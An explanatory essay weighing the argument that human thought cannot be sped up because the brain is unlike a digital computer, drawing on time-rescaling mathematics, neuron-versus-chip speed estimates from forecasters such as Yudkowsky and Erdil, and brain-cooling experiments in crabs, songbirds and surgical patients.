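# Can human thought be sped up if the brain works unlike a digital computer?

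## The claim and four ways to speed up thinking

Speeding up human thought means completing the same thinking in less clock time. If a mathematician needs a week to find a proof, a speed-up would let the same train of thought reach the same proof in an hour. Putting a hundred mathematicians on the problem does not count, because none of them thinks any faster.

A good deal of forecasting depends on whether human thought can be sped up. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) held that uploads, which are computer models of particular people's brains, could run at many times the speed of the originals. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) discussed a bolder idea, the "speed explosion", which he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If artificial minds at human level design the world's computer chips, and need two years of their own working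 time to double the chips' speed, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and an endless series of doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers grants that physical limits would cut the series short, but he thinks human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near them.

All of this assumes that human thought has a speed that someone could increase, which some people doubt.

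### Neurons and computers

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each has a small voltage across its outer membrane, and input from other neurons raises or lowers that voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, most neurons fire a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along a fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, contact points where one neuron influences another. Synapses differ in strength, and lasting changes in them (plasticity) are the basis of learning and memory.

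A digital computer stores both its data and its program in memory as strings of zeros and ones. The processor fetches and carries out the program's instructions one at a time, and a regular electrical pulse, called the clock, sets the speed. Within the limits of the hardware, an engineer can raise the clock rate, and the program will go through the same steps and reach the same answer sooner.

Brains differ from digital computers in architecture, the way a system's parts are arranged and interact to process information. Brains have rhythms but no master clock, their voltages vary continuously, and the synapses that store what a person has learned also do much of the processing. Architecture is distinct from how fast each part works, so two computers can share an architecture and differ only in clock speed.

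### The argument in premises

The case against speeding up thought runs as follows.

1. Human thought depends on the architecture of the brain.
2. That architecture is unlike the architecture of a digital computer.
3. Nobody knows what that architecture is.
4. Therefore, human thought cannot run faster than it does.

Premises 2 and 3 conflict slightly, because someone who knew nothing about the brain's architecture could not say that it differs from a computer's. The sensible reading is that neuroscientists know a fair amount about the brain's parts but much less about how those parts together produce a thought.

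The argument has no standard statement, though several writers have come close to making it in full. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) held that each neuron processes information in a vastly more complex way than a transistor, and that neuroscientists keep finding more detail that a copy might need. These are premises 2 and 3, but Loeb is writing about how long it will take to replicate human intelligence. He doesn't discuss its speed, and he allows that the effort may eventually succeed.

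Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, goes further in *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*. He judges that whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would, "seems impossible on a (classical) computer". Engineers design computers to hold every bit at 0 or 1 despite microscopic randomness. Heninger argues that neurons have no such protection, so tiny, unpredictable fluctuations may grow until they affect what the whole brain does. He added in an exchange with readers that even if we knew how to model neurons, silicon chips would run the model extremely slowly. None of the other writers comes closer to the conclusion, but his remark about speed applies only to silicon chips.

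Chalmers lists older objections to emulating a mind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human cognition. John Searle argued that an emulation might have no mind. These objections are about whether computers can think at all, or think as we do, and have little to do with speed.

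Very fast minds were a constant theme in the debates that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held on his blog in December 2008. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (Yudkowsky, 2008) neither states the argument nor answers it. Yudkowsky does remark there that nothing is special about the timescale on which humans live, which presupposes that minds could run on other timescales. A commenter under the post asked how anyone can call a thing possible without having already designed it. Under another post that month, a reader found comparisons between spike rates and computer clocks unconvincing, partly on the grounds that we have no idea how neurons really work. Together, the two comments contain most of the argument, though the second reader was disputing an estimate and did not say that thought has a fixed speed.

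Three claims are easy to confuse: that we do not know how to speed up thought, that present machines cannot do it, and that nothing could. Loeb's essay supports something like the first, and Heninger's remark about silicon is a version of the second. The conclusion in line 4 is the third, which is much stronger than the other two.

### From "unknown" to "impossible"

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion treats a gap in our knowledge as a property of the brain. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the general form of this mistake. People who do not understand how intelligence works come to feel that it is inherently impenetrable, and they think they have "a positive knowledge of intractability" when they are only ignorant. Yudkowsky was criticizing a different group, researchers who hoped to build AI without understanding it, and he thought their hopes mostly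 foolish. Even so, he conceded that one of their plans, duplicating a brain part by part from detailed scans, would work given enough time and resources.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave an example of a machine that works even though observers can't work out how. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he was answering the argument that humans cannot be machines because no one can find the laws that govern their behaviour. He had put a small program on the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number, and he doubted that a thousand years of watching would be enough.

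If someone opened the machine, copied its store unit by unit, and loaded the copy into a second machine of the same design with a faster clock, the replies would come sooner. The person doing the copying need not understand the program any better than Turing's baffled observer does. So running an architecture can be routine even when inferring it from behaviour is hopeless.

Chalmers relied on the same distinction when he replied to critics of his 2010 article. One of them, the engineer Igor Aleksander, had argued that designing a mind beyond the human level would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that brute-force physical emulation could reach the human level first, and researchers could work out the theory later, when they could experiment on the emulation. Machine learning is a more modest example. As a commenter under the 2012 rerun of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*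 pointed out, it routinely produces algorithms that work well but that people do not understand.

Premise 3 still has some force after this. The copyist at Manchester knew that the store was the thing to copy and that 1,000 units was all of it. Nobody can yet say with confidence which details of a brain matter. The wiring certainly does, but the chemistry inside each cell may too, and a copy that left out something essential would not be a copy of that brain. Forecasters also cannot treat a thousandfold speed-up as settled when no one has built the thing that is to be sped up, but this ignorance does not establish that the speed-up will never come.

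### From "unlike a computer" to "fixed in speed"

The step from premise 2 has a different fault. A thing doesn't have to be a computer for us to raise its speed at will, though it is natural to think so because computers are the most familiar example. A clockmaker who knows no mechanics can cut a pendulum's length to a quarter, and from the same starting angle it will swing through the same angles in half the time.

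The general principle is time rescaling: multiply the rate of every process in a system by the same factor, and the system goes through the same states that much faster. Let x stand for the complete state of a system, such as every voltage and every synaptic strength in a brain, and suppose that x changes according to the rule

dx/dt = F(x).

Here F gives the rate of change in each possible state. If a second system starts in the same state and obeys dx/dt = kF(x), its state at time t is the first system's state at time kt. This follows from the chain rule, because if y(t) = x(kt), then dy/dt = k·F(x(kt)) = kF(y).

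This holds even if F is not digital or simple and nobody has written it down, but everything must be scaled. Any delay d in the system must shrink to d/k, and outside input must arrive k times faster. If the system includes random events, their rates must also rise by a factor of k, and the original and faster runs will then match in their statistics but not state by state.

A single model neuron shows why those conditions matter. Let V be its voltage in millivolts above rest, and suppose a steady input pushes V towards 20 at the rate dV/dt = (20 − V)/20 millivolts per millisecond. Starting from 0, V reaches a firing threshold of 10 after 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, milliseconds. With k = 10, V climbs through the same values and reaches the threshold after about 1.39 milliseconds.

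Suppose next that the input lasts only 10 milliseconds. The original neuron reaches 7.9 millivolts and never fires. The fast neuron also stops at 7.9 millivolts if its input lasts 1 millisecond. If its input still lasts 10 milliseconds, it fires, so it has computed something different. Delays cause a similar problem. Suppose the steady input is back on, and a spike from elsewhere takes 12 milliseconds to travel down a long axon to a neighbouring cell, arriving shortly before the original neuron fires. If the neuron speeds up tenfold and the axon does not, the spike arrives long after the neuron fires. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two spikes came first, so a brain sped up unevenly like this would form different memories.

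The biologist PZ Myers (2012), in *And everyone gets a robot pony*, objected both to copying brains into computers and to running the copies fast. A reader of the ensuing argument took his point to be that a sped-up brain would go insane unless the simulation also covered its body, its hormones and a decent environment. That demand is fair and consistent with the mathematics, in which the body and surroundings are scaled too. Otherwise, a brain running a thousand times faster than ours and listening to ordinary speech would wait nearly seventeen minutes for a one-second word.

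Chalmers deals with premise 2 differently. Suppose Penrose or Dreyfus is right that the brain works by processes no ordinary program captures. Both still allow that the brain may be some sort of mechanical system. If it is, engineers could try to build artificial systems that use the same processes, since an artificial mind need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. His reply concerns whether such a mind is possible, but it also applies to speed.

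Time rescaling does not guarantee that any physical system will obey the faster equation. Chemical reactions, diffusing molecules and pulses in axons have their own rates, which we cannot simply multiply by ten. To conclude that nothing could speed up thought, a defender of the argument would have to add the premise that some process essential to thought has a fixed rate and no faster substitute. This is a positive claim about how the brain works. Premise 3 makes it harder to defend, because someone who does not know what thought depends on has little basis for claiming that it depends on such a process.

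### Four routes

There are four broad ways in which thinking might come to run faster, and each meets the argument at a different point.

The most direct way is to alter the living tissue, for instance by changing its temperature or chemistry. This leaves the brain's architecture in place, so in principle it doesn't require understanding that architecture. But biological processes may not be able to go much faster and still work together. Chalmers expects such limits, and in *Mind Uploading* (2014) he concludes that people who want to match the speed of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Evidence about this route comes from living brains that run slower or faster than usual.

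Another way is to simulate the tissue on a digital computer, which calculates the state of every model neuron at one moment, then at a slightly later moment, and so on. Modellers measure the speed of such a program by its real-time factor, the clock time it needs divided by the biological time it covers. A factor of 0.05 means the simulation runs twenty times faster than the biological process. Premise 2 matters in practice here, because a machine built for one kind of operation must imitate another kind, and may do so slowly. Simulations of a piece of cortex, a fly's brain and the human brain show how slow this can be.

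A third possibility is a faster physical copy of the brain, a device whose currents and voltages obey the brain's equations with a larger k, much as the short pendulum obeys the long one's equation. The device need not be a digital computer, so premise 2 doesn't count against it. Analogue chips with electronic neurons test whether this approach works.

The last route is to do the same thinking with a different architecture, which challenges premise 1. Yudkowsky compares this to flight, since someone who understands lift can see how a thing might fly without being exactly like a bird. Whether the result counts as the same thinking depends on what has to stay the same. A system that solves the same problems by different steps does not pass through the same states, so a defender of premise 1 will say that it has done something else. Language models raise this dispute in practice, because they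 perform many human tasks with a very different architecture.

Two of the cases are theories rather than machines. One holds that thought occurs in quantum events inside neurons, and the other that it depends on the brain's living material. If either theory is right, it might supply the premise the argument lacks, which is that some process essential to thought has no faster substitute.

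## Comparing neurons with transistors

Engineers can already send signals much faster than neurons can, and the best-known argument for speeding up thought rests on the size of this difference. Without faster alternatives, spikes and axons would be obvious candidates for a process that thought depends on and that can't be sped up.

### Spikes, axons and heat

Yudkowsky (2013) concluded in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world could physically run at least a million times faster than it does in the brain. By his figures, neurons spike about 2 to 200 times a second, and axons carry the spikes at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each neural operation also gives off about a million times the physical minimum of heat at room temperature. A mind running a million times faster would get through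 a year of thought in 31 seconds.

A neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing, so it cannot fire more than about 1,000 times a second.

The heat figure is derived from Landauer's principle, a result from thermodynamics that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Yudkowsky assumed 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once a second, though he found sources that disagreed widely about that rate. On these assumptions, the brain uses enough energy for about 70 million erasures per activation. A machine that ran a million times faster on the same 20 watts would still have enough for about 70.

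It is unclear whether 70 erasures are enough to do a synapse's job. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain as computing hardware, thinks counting erasures is the wrong approach. He argues that a synapse performs an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a bit, and that most of the energy goes on moving signals along wires. His *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain's wiring needs at least about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable, and that the brain's actual consumption is within roughly a factor of ten of that. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes his analysis.

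Even if Cannell is right, his figures don't rule out greater speed, though it would take a lot of power. A device with the brain's wiring layout, running a million times faster, would need between 0.1 and 1 megawatt for its wiring alone. The heat figure, however, is much less certain than the two signalling speeds. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, says we are "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works, and so cannot even state precisely how its architecture trades energy against performance.

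### A factor of 10,000

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more cautious claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a popular book about the dangers of superhuman AI. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, they write, while unusually fast neurons spike only a hundred times a second. Even if a single spike's work took 1,000 transistor operations, modern hardware could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. With a chip whose clock ticks a billion times a second (1 GHz), the sum is:

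1,000,000,000 ticks per second ÷ 1,000 ticks per spike = 1,000,000 spikes' worth of work per second

1,000,000 ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000

Nobody has measured how many ticks a spike's work takes, and the 1,000 allowed for it is an assumption. If the work took a million ticks, the chip would be only ten times as fast as the neuron, and at ten million it would be no faster. The calculation also covers only one neuron. Extending it to a brain means assuming that every neuron has its own circuit and that each result reaches the neurons that need it in time for their next step.

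### What one tick of the clock achieves

The AI researcher Ege Erdil had already objected to calculations like this in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). His figures describe graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, as of January 2024, and the delays are for Nvidia's A100.

A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but any useful operation in a neural network takes many ticks. An A100 GPU takes about 30 ticks to read or write data in the L1 cache, its nearest memory, and 200 to 350 ticks to reach the next nearest. The basic operation is matrix multiplication, which a layer of artificial neurons uses to turn its inputs into outputs. Including delays and start-up time, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One big enough to keep most of the chip busy takes at least 100 microseconds.

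A typical language model, by Erdil's estimate, has about 100 layers and at least two multiplications per layer that must wait for the one before. To produce one token, a word or part of a word, the model therefore needs

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds.

That makes 50 tokens a second, which he describes as not too far from human reading speed. The chip can handle many users' requests during the same 20 milliseconds. This raises its throughput, the total work it does per second, but does not reduce its latency, the delay before one step's result is ready for the next. A single train of thought is subject to that delay at every step.

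The 20-millisecond figure assumes that the operator wants good value from the chip. It is not a physical limit, and some machines now produce tokens much faster. Two hundred multiplications at the 4.5-microsecond minimum would take 0.9 milliseconds. A large model's matrices are too big to multiply that quickly unless the operator splits them across many chips. Most of those chips would then be idle much of the time, and exchanging results between them would add delays.

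The factor of 10,000 falls to between 100 and about 2,200 if one matrix multiplication can do the work of one round of spikes. A neuron firing 100 times a second takes 10 milliseconds per spike, which is 100 times as long as a 100-microsecond multiplication and about 2,200 times as long as a 4.5-microsecond one. Both figures are too high for a whole brain, because one GPU could not process all its spikes in that time. With 10¹⁴ synapses, and one multiplication and one addition for each, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 200 milliseconds per round, twenty times as long as the neurons take.

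A commenter under Erdil's post correctly pointed out that the gap between two spikes isn't the timescale of any useful thinking either, so the usual comparison is between events too small to be thoughts. The ratio could still hold for whole thoughts, but only if a brain and a machine needed similar numbers of these events to reach the same result.

Erdil himself prefers to compare throughput. He puts the brain's capacity at the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 chip, and says a language model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. The brain could then produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and he concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But nobody speaks thousands of words a second, so throughput is a poor guide to speed. It is more useful for estimating how much hardware a fast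 mind would need.

### Serial steps and parallel work

The 2025 book revived the dispute. That September, Max Harms, who works on AI alignment, posted the book's passage about the 10,000-fold figure on the forum LessWrong and asked what was wrong with it. One critic had called it an "egregious error" and thought a spike represented far more computation than the book allowed for. Another had called it "utterly false".

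Harms agreed that the usual model of a neuron is too simple and that real neurons may do much more, but he questioned whether this affects speed. Twice as much arithmetic takes twice as long on a machine of fixed size, but with enough hardware, much of the extra work can be done in parallel. The delay then depends on serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another.

To work out whether a neuron with 1,000 synapses fires, a machine multiplies each input by the strength of its synapse, which 1,000 small circuits can do simultaneously. It then adds the products in pairs, reducing 1,000 numbers to 500, then 250, and after ten rounds to one total. Finally, it compares the total with the firing threshold. This makes 12 steps in sequence. A commenter in the 2025 discussion estimated that a multiplication takes around 8 clock ticks. If every step takes that long, the whole calculation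 takes about 100 ticks, well under the book's allowance of 1,000. A neuron with 10,000 synapses would need ten times as many multipliers but only four more rounds of addition, so the calculation would take a third longer.

The same reasoning applies to any calculation. Let W be the total number of operations and D the serial depth, and suppose p processors each do one operation per tick. The calculation takes at least W/p ticks and at least D ticks. If moving data takes no time, a good schedule finishes within W/p + D ticks. More complex neurons mostly raise W. An engineer who can raise p in proportion keeps W/p the same, so the cost rises more than the delay.

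Much of the disagreement under Harms's post was about the phrase "transistor operations". One participant thought 1,000 was far too low, since even a simple model needs an arithmetic operation for every synapse, and each of those involves many transistors. The true number might be in the billions. Another commenter, Max H (not Harms), read the book's 1,000 as sequential clock ticks, with any number of transistors working during each tick. Max H estimated that a circuit for multiplying 16-bit numbers needs about 5,000 logic gates, and that a simple gate needs four transistors. On those figures, the neuron with 1,000 synapses needs about 20 million transistors for its multipliers alone.

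The participant accepted Max H's reading but pointed out that, if it is right, the fast mind might need an enormous cluster of chips. Readers could easily take the book to mean that one chip could host one very fast mind, because a GPU has about as many transistors as a brain has neurons.

After reading Max H's explanation, the critic who had called the passage utterly false withdrew the objection and described the book's argument as pointing in the right direction.

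Richer neurons can slow a machine down, such as when the extra detail forms a chain in which each event inside the cell depends on the one before. Simulations follow such chains in time steps, which are short slices of biological time. Between two spikes 10 milliseconds apart, there are 100 time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. If each step takes 100 clock ticks, a 1 GHz chip gets through all 10,000 ticks in 10 microseconds, and the simulated neuron runs 1,000 times faster than a real one. If thought depended on events so brief that the time steps had to be 1 microsecond long, the simulated neuron would be only ten times faster. At 0.1 microseconds, it would have no speed advantage. Nobody knows how much of this detail thought requires, so here our ignorance of the brain's architecture does make speed hard to predict.

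Hardware can also become so large that signals take too long to cross it. In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models imagined giving every connection in a model its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, and the engineer estimated that the hardware could run one or two million times faster than a brain. Another commenter replied that 10¹⁵ multipliers, enough for a much larger network, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a clock shared across the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second. At that rate, the machine would run about 300 times faster than the brain, which the engineer had put at 1,000 steps a second.

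The engineer answered that modern chips do not need to share one clock. Thousands of them could each work at full speed and exchange results through optical fibres. As the other commenter noted, though, the results would still have to travel between chips, so latency would increase similarly. The increase depends on the layout. Circuits for neurons that mostly signal each other can sit close together, so only the long connections incur the full delay.

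### Power density

Max H thought there was a better measure than clock speed. The argument, which also appeared under Erdil's post, starts from the heat that a cubic centimetre of computing material gives off. A desktop processor produces about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. The brain produces about 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, so the processor gives off 100,000 times as much heat per unit of volume. In the 2025 discussion, Max H used a rougher figure of 10,000.

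For chips running below about 5 GHz, power consumption rises with clock speed. Chips are already close to the limit of how much heat they can shed, but brains are far from it. Max H inferred that anyone who learned to run the brain's computations on silicon could use far more power in the same space, which would make the thinking much faster.

I say "would get" only on Max H's behalf, because power can pay for parallel work just as well as for quick steps.

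The GPUs in Erdil's calculation are dense, hot silicon of this kind, and they still took 20 milliseconds per token. Silicon may also use more energy for the same work. By Erdil's figures, an H100 draws 700 watts to match the arithmetic a brain does on 20 watts. That is 35 times as much power, and dividing 100,000 by 35 leaves about 2,900.

Cannell argued that the brain is slow because it has only 20 watts to run on, and the most efficient way to get a lot of intelligence from that is to spread the power over a very large memory that works very slowly. If he is right, energy limits the brain's speed, and thought itself does not have to be slow. But a faster copy would need more power too. At the brain's own energy per operation, running 10,000 times faster would take 200 kilowatts, and a million times faster would take 20 megawatts.

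### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard found a way to put an upper limit on the number of steps in a thought without knowing how the brain works. People recognise a face or a word within a few hundred milliseconds, and neurons take several milliseconds to pass on a result. If recognition takes 500 milliseconds and each step takes 5, at most 100 steps can follow one another. Yudkowsky's version of the rule is that neurons fire around a hundred times a second, so whatever people do in real time can take at most about a hundred serial steps.

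Billions of neurons may take part in each step, so the total work can be huge. But the brain cannot run a chain of a million operations in half a second, which ordinary computer programs do routinely. The argument therefore supports premise 2, that the brain's architecture is unlike a digital computer's. It also makes a speed-up easier to imagine, because a machine with enough parallel hardware would have to run only about 100 steps in sequence. At the book's 1,000 ticks per step, a 1 GHz chip would finish them in 0.1 milliseconds, 5,000 times faster than the 500 milliseconds a person needs. At Erdil's 100 microseconds per step, they would take 10 milliseconds, which is 50 times faster.

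The count of 100 depends on what we call a step. Inputs arriving on different branches of a neuron can interact before the cell fires, so one step between spikes may contain several smaller steps in sequence, which a machine would also have to perform.

The argument also applies only to quick acts such as recognition. At 100 steps a second, an hour of deliberation could contain 360,000 steps in sequence, and a mathematician's 40-hour week more than 14 million. These are upper limits, and nobody knows how many of the steps depend on earlier ones. Where they do, adding parallel hardware won't help, and the only remedy is to make each step faster. If every step took a thousandth of the time, so would the whole process, whether it was a glance or a week's reasoning. Computers also handle long chains well. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could run through about 10¹⁴ events in sequence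 in a day, compared with fewer than 9 million for a brain at 100 steps a second.

Some deliberation can't proceed until new observations arrive. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast might only become more frustrated about telescope time. If a project spends half its time waiting for instruments, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve its duration.

### The ceiling on signalling speed

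The comparison is most reliable for the speed of signals over a distance. Harms gives about 100 metres a second for axons with an insulating sheath and more than half the speed of light for wires. A signal crossing 10 centimetres takes 1 millisecond in the axon and less than a nanosecond in the wire, which is at least 1.5 million times faster. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which limits the advantage to 3 million times. This limit falls as the machine grows. If a connection that spans 10 centimetres in the brain had to span 10 metres in the machine, the advantage would be at most 30,000 times, and over a kilometre at most 300 times.

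Physics allows much faster signalling than the brain's, so slow axons do not prove that thought has a fixed speed. To estimate the speed of an actual machine, a forecaster would need to know how many steps in human thought must happen in sequence, how much hardware each neuron requires and how far apart the parts must sit. None of these can be worked out from the ratio of a gigahertz clock to a neuron's spike rate.

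Yudkowsky himself was wary of treating the numbers as a forecast. In 2013 he noted that chips had barely gained serial speed since 2004, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware. He also could not rule out that the first advanced AI would take up a large share of the world's computing power and still think more slowly than a person, even though it would run on the same gigahertz transistors used in the 10,000 calculation.

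## Living brains that run slower or faster

Almost everything a neuron does slows down in the cold. Spikes last longer and travel more slowly, and synapses take longer to pass signals on. Biologists can slow part of a living brain without rewiring it by cooling it a few degrees, then see whether the animal's behaviour only slows down or becomes disordered.

In *Using focal cooling to link neural dynamics and behavior*, Banerjee, Egger and Long (2021) describe a simple case in crabs. About 30 neurons control the muscles of a crab's stomach, and they keep up their rhythm even when removed from the animal. Three types of cell fire in a repeating sequence. The cycle takes longer at 15°C than at 23°C, but the 23°C recording closely matches the 15°C one when stretched evenly, apart from details such as slightly more spikes per burst at 23°C. This is very nearly time rescaling, in which every process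 changes speed by the same factor. The rhythm varies fourfold, from about 0.7 to 2.9 cycles a second, over the range of temperatures at which it keeps working.

### Cooling a songbird's brain

A male zebra finch practises his courtship song for months, unlike the crab, whose rhythm needs no learning. The finished song repeats a motif that lasts between half a second and a second. Each motif contains several syllables of about 100 milliseconds, and the sound within a syllable can change in 10 milliseconds. Two performances differ in length by only about 1%, so even a small change of speed is detectable.

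Two clusters of neurons in the forebrain, HVC and RA, are essential to the song. HVC sends signals to RA, and RA drives the neurons that control the vocal muscles. Each HVC neuron that connects to RA fires one short burst per motif, always at the same point in it, and different neurons fire at different points. Before 2008, nobody knew whether one of these areas set the timing of the whole song or different areas controlled different timescales.

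Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, reasoned that cooling a brain area should slow the song only if that area helps to set its timing. They built a 0.7-gram device that cooled HVC on both sides through the membrane above it. All ten birds immediately sang more slowly and continued to do so for an hour or more. The motif lengthened by 16.9% to 44.9%, depending on the bird, while the sounds themselves changed only slightly.

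Cooling stretched the song by similar proportions at every timescale. For each degree of cooling, the sounds within syllables lengthened by 2.88%, the intervals between the starts of syllables by 3.05%, and the intervals between the starts of motifs by 3.19%. The silent gaps between syllables lengthened slightly more, by 3.70% on average, so the stretching was close to uniform but not exactly so.

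When Long and Fee instead cooled RA by as much as 10°C in four birds, the song slowed only slightly, and no more than they expected from the small amount of cold that reached HVC. That much cooling was enough to cut the spontaneous firing of RA neurons in anaesthetised birds to about 40% of its normal rate. RA seems to take its timing from HVC, which explains how cooling HVC, a small part of the bird, could slow the entire song.

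When Long and Fee cooled HVC on only one side, the song slowed less than when they cooled both sides, and it stretched unevenly. Some sounds lengthened when the left side was cold, and others when the right side was. The birds still sang recognisable songs, so the two sides must get back in step several times during each motif. A brain can evidently tolerate some unevenness in speed if it can resynchronise its parts.

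### Warmer brains and faster songs

Finch song also speeds up naturally. Males sing slightly faster to a female than they do alone, and Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, attributed the difference to a warmer brain. They put tiny thermometers into the brains of eight males and showed each bird a female for five minutes at a time. Within two minutes, the male's brain had warmed by about 0.9°C, both in HVC and in an area with no role in song.

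The timing of the change is good evidence that heat caused it. Males sang at their usual pace when the female first appeared, which is when they seemed to be paying her the most attention. The song then quickened over the next minute or so, in step with the rising temperature. It sped up by about 3.2% per degree, and temperature accounted for roughly 90% of the difference between songs sung to a female and songs sung alone. The song is a learned behaviour, and it sped up in an intact brain, but only very slightly.

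In the 2008 experiment, Long and Fee's device cooled RA, the nearest song area, by no more than 0.5°C. This is evidence against the possibility that the cold spread to a neighbouring area that sets the pace. Banerjee and colleagues add that cooling HVC alone slows the song by about as much per degree as natural changes in the temperature of the whole brain do. If other areas contributed much to the timing, changing the whole brain's temperature should have a larger effect.

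Hamaguchi and colleagues objected in 2016 that a network of several regions produces the timing, and that each step of the song relies on signals that leave HVC and return through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Elmaleh, Kranz and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Sleep replay reveals premotor circuit structure for a skilled behavior*, using sleeping finches, whose song neurons spontaneously run through fragments of the song. They destroyed the thalamic relay in three birds overnight. The fragments continued with the same precision and still ran from one syllable into the next, although the birds could not sing normally the following day. Cooling HVC slowed the fragments by about 2.6% per degree.

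A newer experiment, in singing birds rather than sleeping ones, makes it less likely that HVC needs outside help when the bird is awake. UT Southwestern's *Birds' songs may help unlock brain patterns behind speech* (2026) reports that a team led by Todd Roberts and Massimo Trusel made HVC neurons sensitive to light. A flash lasting a few milliseconds made a singing bird stop and start its song again from the beginning. The team also controlled the activity of HVC's inputs and found that the bird could finish a song without any of them, though it needed the thalamus to start one.

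Even if the song's timing depended on a wider network, its speed would still change with temperature. Speeding it up would just mean warming more tissue.

### Cooling the speech areas of awake patients

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations to locate the areas needed for speech. *Functional Segregation of Cortical Regions Underlying Speech Timing and Articulation* (Long, Katlowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes cooling small patches of cortex in 16 such patients during surgery for epilepsy or a tumour. The patients recited the days of the week or a short run of numbers while a probe lowered the temperature by an estimated 6.6°C at a depth of 4 millimetres.

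The results were messier than in finches. Cooling stretched some part of the speech at 10 of the 39 sites that the team analysed, compressed it at 6, and had no significant effect on timing at 24. One site showed both stretching and compression. When speech stretched, vowels lengthened more than consonants. Cooling Broca's region, an area towards the front of the left hemisphere, mostly changed the timing of speech. Cooling the nearby speech motor cortex mostly made the words less clear.

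Cooling at least one of the sites made speech faster, so cold does not simply slow speech down. Speech depends on several interacting areas, and slowing one of them can apparently speed up speech. The experiment shows that the pace of human speech depends on the physical state of particular tissue. But people can recite the weekdays with hardly any thought, so it provides little evidence about reasoning.

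Cooling parts of an animal's brain can slow simple decisions as well as movements. Banerjee and colleagues describe an experiment in which cooling the medial prefrontal cortex made animals respond later in a task that required them to judge time, while cooling the motor cortex did not. In another experiment, cooling the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, slowed both its activity and the animals' decisions.

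### How far warming could go

If a brain runs faster when it is warmer, the obvious way to speed up thought is to add heat. The trouble is that different processes speed up by different amounts. Biologists measure this with a number called Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when its temperature rises by 10°C. For a rise of ΔT degrees, the speed-up is

k = Q10^(ΔT/10).

The Q10 values below come from Banerjee and colleagues, and the other columns follow from the formula.

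| Process | Q10 | Speed after warming by 4°C | Warming needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes travelling along an axon | 1.3 | 1.11 times | 26°C |
| Rate of repeated spiking | 2 | 1.32 times | 10°C |
| The crab's stomach rhythm | 2.3 | 1.40 times | 8°C |
| A voltage rhythm in the inferior olive, in the brainstem | 4 | 1.74 times | 5°C |

Four degrees of warming would speed up the most temperature-sensitive process in the table by 74% and the least sensitive by only 11%. That breaks the condition for time rescaling, because signals would reach neurons late, after the neurons' state had already changed.

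Some circuits tolerate temperature changes well. The processes behind the crab's rhythm speed up by different amounts when warmed, with Q10 values from 1.6 to 3, yet the cells keep firing in the right order and at the right points in the cycle. Crabs live in water that warms and cools, so they may have evolved this tolerance. Humans keep their brains at a nearly constant temperature and have had less need for it.

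Slowing the brain unevenly can also change what an animal does. In *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, researchers cooled HVC in canaries, and the syllables stretched smoothly for the first 5°C. With further cooling, many complex syllables broke into shorter pieces. Banerjee and colleagues found that cooling part of the motor cortex in Alston's singing mouse, a Central American rodent, made the song longer but left each note at its normal length. The cooled area seems to control how long the mouse sings, while a circuit elsewhere, still at its normal temperature, went on producing notes at the usual rate.

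Heat would injure a brain long before making it much faster. Banerjee and colleagues warn that heating brain tissue can cause seizures and lasting damage, and heatstroke sets in when the body reaches about 40°C. Warming from 37°C to 40°C would speed up a process with the crab rhythm's Q10 by 28%, and one with the Q10 of axons by 8%. A tenfold speed-up would require heating the first process to about 65°C and the second to about 125°C.

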